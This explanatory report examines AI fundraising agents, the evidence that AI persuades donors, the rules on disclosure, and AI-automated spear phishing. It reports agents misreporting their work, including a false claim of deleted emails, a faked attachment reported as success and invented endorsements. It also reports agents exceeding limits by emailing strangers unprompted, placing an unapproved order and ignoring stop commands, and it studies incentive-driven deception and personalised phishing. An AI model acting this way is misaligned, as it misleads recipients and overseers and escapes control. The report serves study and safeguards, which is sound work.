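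A college could run an inexpensive trial to measure how much a VEO adds to donations. It would randomly assign half of 2,000 similar donors to the VEO and send the other half its usual mail. If the first half gave $60,000 and the second $45,000, the VEO would have added $15,000, a quarter of the $60,000 that a press release would report. Givzey says that its average partner gets back about four times what it pays each year. If three quarters of that money would have come in anyway, the partner only breaks even. No controlled trial of the VEO appears to be public, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of the money it adds.

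### Experiments with real donations

Experiments with other systems do have control groups, and they show that language models can persuade people to give. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text chat with a canvasser, a chat with Claude Opus 4.6, or a chat with an AI about something unrelated. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence a person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

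The AI's speed may explain part of its lead. In the team's related experiments on political opinions, AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Speed matters less by email, since a fundraiser can spend all afternoon on one letter, but a fundraiser can't spend that long on each of 1,000 donors.

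The political experiments also found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell which was which. If the same is true of donation appeals, an agent that exaggerates what £10 buys will raise about as much money as an accurate one, and donors are unlikely to correct it.

The effect on giving did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The study tested one ten-minute chat rather than a year of contact, so it neither supports nor refutes Givzey's claim that VEOs build relationships.

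AI has a much smaller advantage in one-way messages. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments, each with about 650 Americans, who read six short posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus. The average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus in the first experiment and 13.3% in the second, compared with 12.7% and 10.5% for the average human-written post. The difference was less than a third of a cent per post. The human writers were students and members of the public, so professional fundraisers might have done better.

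Caffier and colleagues also tested posts personalized by age, sex, politics and religion. These raised more than a generic post only in the second experiment. In both experiments, posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader raised less than correctly tailored ones. A charity with out-of-date records may therefore do better with a generic letter.

Just discussing a donation with an AI may not change how much someone gives. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), most of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and the rest served as advisers. Neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed what the deciders gave. The most likely reason this result differs from the canvassing experiment's is that Claude was instructed to raise money, whereas these advisers were there to help someone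 decide.

### When donors know it is an AI

The researchers in the canvassing and cancer-charity experiments did not tell donors that an AI was involved. Fundraisers that are openly AI, such as the VEO, might do worse. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 American donors, 31% expected to be less likely to give if a charity used AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Do Donors Feel About A.I.?* *2025 Donor Perceptions of AI Report* (Koshy and Chappell, 2025) found that 92% of donors wanted charities to be transparent about using AI, while 61% thought it could improve fundraising.

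People's predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence, and experimental results conflict. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) reports that people were less willing to donate when they learned that AI rather than a person had designed an appeal, because they suspected manipulation. The drop in willingness was smaller when the charity explained that AI reduced its overheads.

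Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes almost the opposite reaction. Thomas Talhelm and his co-authors gave 345 people 100 tokens, which they later exchanged for money, and showed them an appeal for a sick girl. The fundraiser was openly identified as either an AI or a human, and told the girl's story as "I" or as "she".

| Fundraiser | Tokens given, first person | Tokens given, third person |
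|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human | 50.2 | 74.7 |

Averaged over the two versions, the AI received about five fewer tokens than the human, whereas the wrong choice of "I" or "she" reduced donations to either by about 25. In supplementary results, participants suspected the human fundraisers of more manipulation than the AI, and AI messages that posed as human raised less than openly artificial ones. The researchers had expected an AI's first-person story to seem strange, and it is odd that an AI that discloses what it is raises more when it speaks as a sick child.

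People may mind an AI that speaks to them openly less than a charity that uses one behind the scenes, but this is a guess. Donors may also judge charities more strictly than businesses. *Revealing AI use can hurt nonprofit results and relationships*, an article by the fundraising vendor MarketSmart, describes an experiment in which people were offered a canvas bag by a company or a charity, with the money going to children either way. Disclosing the use of AI reduced payments only when the charity offered the bag. General dislike of AI seems to matter little once people are in a conversation. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people with unfavourable views of AI and chatbots did not give significantly less to a charity represented by a chatbot.

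### AI Village's two fundraisers

AI Village is an experiment in which the public watches several AI agents use computers and the internet to pursue a shared goal. Its agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025. In 2026 more capable models tried again, this time for Doctors Without Borders, and raised $510 from 17 donors, an average of $30 each.

In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the fall in donations mainly to a smaller audience. Spectators gave most of the money in 2025, when they could talk to the agents and help them. In 2026 the organisers closed the chat to humans, and fewer people followed along. AI agents had also become common at work, so a fundraiser run by them was no longer much of a novelty.

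The agents then aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which have no money. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. According to an AI Digest summary, which was written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and warns of possible inaccuracies, the agents believed for weeks that they had beaten the previous year's total, which they thought was $232. They also built a 29-page campaign site, two games and a thank-you note generator. One supporter said the generator felt like a lie because the agents had not written the notes. By then the agents needed permission for unsolicited outreach, after earlier agents had sent strangers unwanted and false emails.

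The two fundraisers differ in too many ways to show whether newer models are better at raising money. A list of past donors would probably help a fundraising agent more than a better model would. The Village agents could make a website, a video and a quiz in days but had few people to show them to, whereas a VEO starts with a list of 1,000 people, most of whom remember the university.

### Political campaigns

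Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) reported that Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats, compared AI-assisted emails with emails written by people alone in 2023. In July, it sent both versions of one email for 16 campaigns, using Google's Bard. From late September until the November election, it tested 25 emails for four Virginia House campaigns, this time using ChatGPT. A person reviewed and edited every AI draft. The AI-assisted emails raised 3.5 times as much per work hour as those written by people alone in the first round, and 4.4 times as much in the second.

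These figures measure saved labour at least as much as persuasion. If someone spends two hours writing an email that raises $1,000, the campaign earns $500 per work hour. If the same person spends half an hour editing an AI draft that also raises $1,000, the rate rises to $2,000, even though donors gave no more. The models are long obsolete and the test did not involve agents, but the time saving is easy to believe.

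Campaigns can use that time to write better emails or to send more of them. The makers of Quiller, a tool that drafts fundraising emails for Democrats and progressive groups, promise fewer emails. In Campaigns & Elections' *Can AI Help Fundraisers Create Deeper Connections With Donors?* (2025), an executive at Grassroots Analytics, which had just bought Quiller, described the aim as "sending less to raise more". Campaigns would use data to find the people most likely to give and the issues they care about, and wouldn't email everyone else. But a campaign that pays almost nothing for each extra email has little financial reason to leave those people out.

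Few political consultants use agents for such work. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 of its members, found that 57% used AI every day but only 13% actively used agents in their work. Daily AI use was higher among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%). Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) found a similar gap in video advertising, where one Republican Senate candidate used AI to show his opponent saying things the opponent had never said.

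In the 2026 midterm campaign, most reporting on AI that converses with voters was about text messages, not email. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes companies whose software answers in a candidate's voice. A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. Vector Political, one of these companies, says 5 to 10% of people respond and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages, which works out to 5 to 20 long conversations per 1,000 voters texted. The software also records what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages.

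Sellers say this lets campaigns listen to voters on a scale that volunteers never could. Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides fundraising technology to progressives, thinks it is too risky because a chatbot may give false information and people can get it to say horrific things in the candidate's name. Jessica Alter, who co-founded Tech for Campaigns and ran the 2023 email test, says AI should not be used "to, like, rescue channels that people already hate". A woman in Cleveland told Javaid that she got up to five political texts a day and could not tell who had sent them.

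### Deceptive appeals that need no AI

Much of that hatred comes from fundraising methods that do not depend on AI. In *Hook and Squeeze*, the political scientist Bonica (2026) combined federal records of more than 300 million political donations with donors' ages from voter registration lists. He identified 145 Democratic-aligned political action committees, or PACs, that raise money with high-pressure emails, texts and advertisements and spend much of the money on more such appeals. Their messages announce false deadlines and 400% matching gifts, and one told recipients of their "appointment to the Social Security Advisory Board".

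Most people delete such messages, but about 138,000 donors, whose average age is 75, have each given to these PACs at least 100 times. They gave almost half of the $1.4 billion the PACs have raised since 2017, or roughly $5,000 each. A 91-year-old woman in a senior living facility gave more than 25,000 times, totaling over $250,000. Bonica argues that Republicans adopted these methods first and lost many of their small donors as a result.

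The PACs dispute parts of this. Bonica estimates that the largest network spent 64 cents of every dollar it raised on more fundraising. The share works out to 45 cents by its lawyers' figures, mostly because the two sides classify Facebook advertisements differently. Lawyers for the party's congressional committees deny that the committees target the elderly. Bonica does not accuse them of it, but argues that nobody has to select vulnerable people when a message goes to everyone and mainly the vulnerable respond. The New York Times worked on the investigation for eight months and then dropped it, a decision that The Nation (2026) also covered.

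Human fundraisers wrote to these donors repeatedly because they kept giving. An agent instructed to raise as much as possible and concentrate on people who respond could find the same donors without being told to look for the old or confused. Nathan Chappell, an executive at the data firm DonorSearch, warned in 2024 that a very persuasive program would not distinguish asking from manipulating. A charity can reduce the danger by setting a software limit on how often the agent may ask one person for money and by requiring staff to review any sudden run of gifts.

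ActBlue, which processes most Democratic online donations, has since banned impersonating candidates and making unverified claims of matching gifts. Even so, donations to the PACs over the following four months were 33% higher than in the same months of 2023.

### The rules on asking for money

In the United States, fundraising email is subject to fewer rules than sales email. The CAN-SPAM Act covers messages whose main purpose is commercial, so it generally doesn't cover appeals for charitable gifts and political donations. The Act therefore doesn't require a campaign to let people unsubscribe from these emails. Google's limit on spam complaints also applies to them, so mailbox providers may restrict an unpopular campaign more than the law does.

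Charities must instead follow state law. About 40 states require them to register before asking residents for money, and many also regulate companies paid to solicit donations. These laws often distinguish a paid solicitor, who asks donors for money, from a consultant, who only advises the charity. A program that independently asks for gifts and follows up looks more like a solicitor, but legislators wrote these laws with human telephone callers in mind, and each state has its own definition. General fraud laws apply to false appeals whether a person or a program writes them.

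Federal election law requires a political committee to identify itself when it sends more than 500 substantially similar emails. Like Spamhaus's definition of spam, this test becomes harder to apply when an agent writes each message separately. Emails still count as substantially similar if only the name or town at the top changes, but it is less clear whether they do when the argument changes too. It is also illegal to pose fraudulently as a candidate or party to raise money. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write special rules for AI, explaining that this ban applies whatever technology the impostor uses.

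Britain's consent rule for marketing email also applies to appeals from charities and political parties. A 2025 Act lets charities, but not parties, email existing supporters without consent if they offer a simple way to refuse.

Few of these rules require anyone to mention AI. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, as Javaid reports, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July 2026. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), but many of these laws concern fake images and recordings, not written emails. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, which does not include asking for a charitable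 gift. The European Union's AI Act has no exception for charities. From August 2026, it requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

### Whether disclosure should be mandatory

The main argument for a disclosure rule is that donors care who is writing to them. Someone who answers a friendly note from "Ava" with news of a bereavement may think a person at the university will read it. Josh Justice, whose company runs a texting platform for campaigns, thinks campaigns should immediately tell voters when they are talking to a bot, and considers AI conversations with voters unethical even then. The Chicago Booth experiments also suggest that disclosure may do a charity little harm.

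Other experiments suggest that disclosing that a fundraiser is an AI reduces donations, which hurts the people the charity helps. A rule requiring disclosure would also put honest organisations at a disadvantage against fraudsters, who will ignore it. In the United States, it might also face a constitutional challenge. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of earlier collections had reached charities. But the court indicated that a state may require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals, and disclosing that the fundraiser is an AI seems closer to that.

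Labelling an appeal as AI-generated does not make it true, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. The false deadlines in Bonica's investigation would need no label if a person wrote them. Most consultants appear to agree that disclosure does not make invented content acceptable. In the AAPC survey, 91% considered it unethical to invent voters' testimonials with AI without saying so, and 69% still considered it unethical with a disclosure.

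The hardest practical question is which messages a rule should cover. If it covers any use of AI in an email, nearly all fundraising mail may soon carry the same notice, and readers will start to ignore it. A narrower rule could apply only when software sends a donor a reply that no person has read. That would cover the VEO's conversations and the campaigns' text bots, but not a letter that a fundraiser drafted with ChatGPT and then edited. Organisations could avoid the label by having an employee approve hundreds of replies an hour, so the rule would need to define what counts as reading one.

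## Unwanted and false messages from agents that were not told to deceive

An organisation that uses an agent can send false appeals that nobody there wrote or wanted, unlike the false deadlines in Bonica's investigation, which somebody chose to write. This can happen if the organisation just gives the agent an ambitious goal and a mail account and doesn't read the messages. The best-documented example comes from AI Village, the experiment whose agents also raised money for charity. Sage, the nonprofit that runs it, had nothing to sell and did not ask the agents to deceive anyone.

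### The emails of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, Sage told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks which benefits a person is eligible for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. When the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle, the agents copied a New York Times game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

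Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Made-up addresses would not stop emails from a sales agent with a database of real contacts.

Most of the agents described the puzzle accurately at first and began to invent things after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used it as a warm-up, and Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had adopted it nationwide. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and player numbers. Sonnet 4.5 invented things from the start, telling the host of a games channel that it had followed the channel "for years".

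### How a refusal became an endorsement

Only one charity, Heifer International, replied about the benefits tool. Two of its representatives declined in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 read its reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this to mean that the charity had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but also "validated" the tool, and that this gave them "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people trust a product.

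The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, although OpenAI's o3, another agent in the Village, had run that test. In another email, the supposed tester was Heifer's senior director. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two more organisations that were about to do the same. Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer saw potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1, which had received a refusal of its own, eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

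Opus 4.1's notes help to explain this. Each agent keeps a file of notes, which the software adds to every prompt. Opus 4.1's file held both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's remark about social proof, with nothing to connect them. Whenever Opus 4.1 wrote another promotional email, its prompt included both, and it used the flattering one. When a note doesn't record its source, another agent's guess also looks the same as a fact. Tekofsky suspects that o3 deceived itself in a similar way, by making up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data and later forgetting that it was fake. In an earlier project, o3 convinced the other agents that a list of 93 contacts existed, and they wasted more than eight hours on it.

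Other companies' models sent far fewer emails. GPT-5 sent seven and also invented endorsements, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones, and o3 sent none. Seven emails are too few to show that Gemini was more honest than the other models. Most of the Claude agents sent five to ten emails about the puzzle before one contained a falsehood, so Gemini may have stopped too early for one to appear. A model that put a falsehood in a third of its emails would still write seven truthful ones in a row about 6% of the time. That calculation assumes the emails are independent, but one false note can lead to falsehoods in every later email from the same agent. Because the Village runs one copy of each model with one set of notes, a hundred emails from Haiku 4.5 amount to little more than one observation.

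### Random acts of kindness

On 22 December 2025 Sage asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors, reports that the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and educators. They counted each email as a completed act once they had checked that it was in the Sent folder, even if the recipient had not replied. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts but had only one confirmed warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business in Canada.

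One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the Village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a software change, spent about six minutes filling in and sending the message, logged the act as complete and began choosing its next recipient. The email identified its sender as an AI, and its account of Pike's career contained none of the fabrications seen that autumn.

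Even so, Pike posted that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. He attacked the industry for using vast resources and then having its machines thank him for simpler software. Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked Opus 4.5 to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, wrote back "Stop."

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that the experiment took up the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought Tekofsky's article on the autumn emails missed the point by focusing on their errors, since everybody knows that agents make mistakes. In his view, the problem was letting them email strangers without human review. He also criticised Sage for signing the emails with the model's name, because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

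Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied that the agents had emailed few people until recently. They had email accounts because Sage wanted to see how they handled real tasks, such as organising an event. He conceded that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions during the poverty project, but thought the emails had wasted very little time. He is probably right about the time, since a few hundred short emails take only a few hours to read in total. But Willison's objection would still apply if the emails had taken no time at all, because none of the recipients had agreed to take part.

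On 26 December Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and soon afterwards to stop posting unrequested comments and code on GitHub. Willison first thought an instruction was a weak remedy and that Sage should have disabled the accounts. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free mail account elsewhere, so Sage would need the instruction anyway. In 2026 Sage added a tool that let agents request permission to contact strangers. According to AI Digest, a bug lost all the requests made on the tool's first day, and approvals were slow after that.

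### Error, pressure or lying

Ordinary error explains some of the autumn emails. The invented addresses, for instance, did not help the agents reach their goals. But error alone should also have produced some mistakes that made the tool sound worse, and nearly all the ones Tekofsky describes made it sound better.

The goal could produce that bias without any plan to deceive. Before Sonnet 3.7 invented its player numbers, its visible reasoning was only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Promotional emails usually contain such numbers, so a model that writes a typical one will include them even if it has none to report.

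Calling the emails lies would require evidence that the agents treated the statements as false when they wrote them. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive behind the emails. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Sage later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about one in 1,700) in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so, usually a web address or an action it had not taken. The search could have missed fabrications that the agents didn't mention in their reasoning, and Opus 4.1 had the correct information in its notes. "Something like lying" fairly describes its last emails about Heifer, though carelessness could have produced much the same emails.

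A larger study found the same ambiguity. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The agents' instructions were to make a profit and did not mention honesty or deception. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive, and about two thirds of those contained a false factual claim. Reasoning was available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and the main AI judge found no stated intention to deceive in any of them. Two other judges, built on different models, found four and five cases.

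The agents rarely checked what they wrote. Only a fifth of the emails with a checkable claim came immediately after the agent had checked any such claim. Checking also did not seem to help much. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank ledger that the sender could open, and in 73% of cases the sender had read it within the past simulated day. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent with access to the right records will report them correctly. The agents were also more likely to send a bad email after receiving one, which fits how the Heifer story spread.

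### Models trained or told to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether the pressure to persuade makes models less truthful. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o mini chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the source material, and the table gives the share it judged to contain misrepresentation or disinformation.

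| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The share rose in every case except Llama's social media posts, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case included a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product description.

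The increases are smaller than they sound. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's results also don't fit well with the idea that models trade honesty for sales. Training on winners increased its misleading pitches by more than half but barely changed how often it won.

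Simulated buyers are a further weakness. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that 18.9% of real customers resisted after a push to close the sale, compared with only 10.7% of simulated ones. Training on simulated buyers may therefore reward pushiness that would lose real sales. El and Zou did check their results with people, but only for one model and one task: people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

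Models can also become less truthful without any training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four older models wrote product listings in competition with rivals. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63 to 80% of the attributes they added had no support in the product's record. Of six wordings of the instruction, only a warning about lost reputation helped substantially, and only with two of the four models. The set-up gave the agents unusually strong reasons to invent features, because they saw only some of each product's real ones and sold nearly the same goods as their rivals. Still, a company might plausibly tell its sales agent both to be honest and to do whatever it takes to win.

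Persuasive messages may be less accurate partly because they contain more claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the most persuasive settings produced 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. Six or seven of the 22 (29.7%) were inaccurate. But among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. This suggests that the false claims are a by-product rather than the cause of persuasion, though the study doesn't settle the question. If so, an operator could ask for fewer claims and check each one, but the messages would probably be less persuasive.

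For charities, counting false claims also misses deception by omission. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives the example of a model that plays a charity worker and answers a donor's questions without mentioning the charity's weaknesses. The researchers judged this deceptive, but it did not show up in their count of false statements.

### Large differences between newer models

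Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and some of their successors do much better. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Amazon and other services. Each task included some pressure, such as a broken tool, a limit on searches or a threat to the agent's future use. Claude Opus 5 misled its user in none of the runs that received a clear verdict, GPT-6 Astra did so in a few, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. After reaching its search limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation from a mailbox, although it had deleted none.

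In another task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a text file, gave it the label's name, emailed it as if it were the original and reported success. The second agent scored higher on task completion. A company that judges agents by finished tasks, or by replies and meetings, could easily prefer the second agent too.

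*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to separating lies from mistakes. It had 18 models act as customer-service agents for companies that would profit from denying customers what they were owed. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and the researchers scored only the cases it got right. Nobody told the models to lie, but the incentive was enough for some of them to make false claims about something they had just answered correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half of the cases, and the average across all the models was about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did.

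*DecepEval* (2026) found that agents with an incentive withheld problems or overstated what they had finished more often than they made up facts. The choice of model now matters a great deal, but these tests are an incomplete guide to email outreach because they consist of separate tasks or short series of conversations. The Village's agents went wrong over dozens of emails, while their notes grew less accurate.

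### Agents that wrote to strangers in 2026

Other people's agents still emailed researchers after Sage's ban. In late February 2026 the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin received "A note from an unusual reader" about his paper on AI consciousness. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* traced it to a system built at Stanford, with memory and web access, that contacted researchers on its own. Futurism cautioned that a person might have prompted the agent to write it. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes a similar email to the researcher Cameron Berg from "Isabella Cognita", an agent that ran on Claude Opus 5. Recipients usually cannot tell how much of such a message was a person's idea.

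In March, an agent called Gaskell, one of seven agents organising a technology event under the supervision of three people, offered a reporter an exclusive. It had offered the same exclusive to other reporters, according to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*. Gaskell refused to name them because the list was confidential, but revealed the names when the reporter asked for its raw logs. The logs also showed that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

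In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One agent described itself as a Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its three rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human. These are sensible rules against fraud, but none of them protected strangers from unwanted email.

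Some agents send unwanted messages because of a fault. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 messages to the software engineer Chris Boyd and his wife, and spammed random contacts, after he gave it access to his text messages.

### What operators can do

The most direct safeguard is for a person to approve each message before it goes out. Reviewing the Village's 300 autumn emails at two minutes each would have taken ten hours, or an hour per working day. That is little work to prevent false claims, such as telling charities that Heifer had endorsed the tool. A sales agent that sends 6,000 emails a month would need 200 hours of review, more than one full-time job. An operator of that size could instead approve only the first message to each stranger, or approve a short list of facts and forbid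 the agent to add to it.

The approval has to be part of the sending tool. Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to ask before it acted on her inbox. *Incident 1542* (2026) in the AI Incident Database records her report that the agent lost this instruction when its software condensed a long history. She said the agent tried to delete her emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. Built-in approval works best for an agent with a few narrow tools. The Village's agents could use a whole computer, so they could have found another way to send mail.

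Operators can also have software check each claim against its source. Li and colleagues built such a check for their study. A language model lists the factual claims in an email, and ordinary code compares them with the records. An outreach agent could be required to link any statement about another organisation to the message in which that organisation made it. The link for "validated" would have led to Heifer's refusal. The agent could not send a claim with no record behind it, such as the one about the teachers. The check will miss some falsehoods, because the model sometimes fails to list a claim and an omission leaves nothing to compare.

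Sending limits reduce the harm from messages that get past the other checks. A cap on new recipients per day gives the operator time to notice a problem, and a rule that stops an agent after five rejected addresses would probably have ended the autumn campaign within a day or two. A complaint to one agent should also stop every other agent on the project. In December the agents had divided the work, so a person who asked one to stop could still have heard from the other nine.

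## Whether automated research on each target makes phishing more effective

Safeguards like these help operators who want their agents to write truthful emails. Fraudsters want to deceive people, and an agent that researches each target before writing to them could make that much easier.

Attackers used to research only a few targets because the work took so long. Someone who spends half an hour on each target can write to about 16 people in a working day, which is profitable only if the targets are valuable, such as employees who approve large payments. Everyone else gets generic phishing, which costs almost nothing to send but is easier to recognise. Researchers worry that agents remove this limit, so that a school caretaker could get a message as well researched as the one to a finance director. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and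 colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate from the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. Automation would probably do less damage than that comparison implies, because criminals chose those targets for the money or access they could provide, and few caretakers can provide either.

Early demonstrations measured only the cost of writing the emails. In 2023, Julian Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write spear phishing emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, at a few cents per email, but did not send them. Later researchers sent their emails and counted clicks.

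### A trial with 101 volunteers

The best-known result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). For their 2024 trial, the researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated where they studied or worked and in what field. They agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and learned only afterwards that the emails were simulated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks.

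The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups. The control group got an ordinary spam email about a research workshop, which the team had toned down until it passed spam filters. The second group got an email about a place on a research project, which the researchers, who are experts in phishing, wrote themselves. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web to compile a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email. In one of these groups, the researchers could correct the profile and the text before the email went out. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

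| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8%, it found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described the wrong person. The volunteers had stated their affiliation and field, which made them easier to identify. With only a name and an address, the tool would have had more trouble telling apart people who share a name.

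The automated emails were almost certainly more effective than toned-down spam, but the trial was too small to show that they were as good as the experts' email. One click more or less changes each group's rate by about four percentage points, and the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts' email also had a fault that made the link extend over the rest of the text for 11 of its 24 recipients. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Heiding and colleagues rightly point out that this difference may be due to chance, but without the fault the experts' rate might have been nearer 40%.

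The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of researching each person, because everyone in the experts' group got the same message apart from their name. The experts knew only that they were writing to students and researchers, but in such a uniform group, one attractive general offer got as many clicks as emails based on 26 individual profiles. The personal details did make the AI emails more believable. When volunteers explained their decisions, about 40% of those who got AI emails cited personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

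Industry reports repeat the 54% figure for AI phishing, which may make readers think that several studies agree. When it appears beside 12% for ordinary phishing, both figures match this trial's results exactly. The trial appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2026, so two academic references can also describe the same 14 clicks. A report adds independent evidence only if it describes its own emails and recipients.

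### A trial with 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of its regular phishing training. Their software started with only email addresses. It searched the web for each one and read the first five results. Small open models on the team's own hardware then wrote a profile of the person, chose a plausible sender and composed the email. The researchers checked every email before it went out and removed four.

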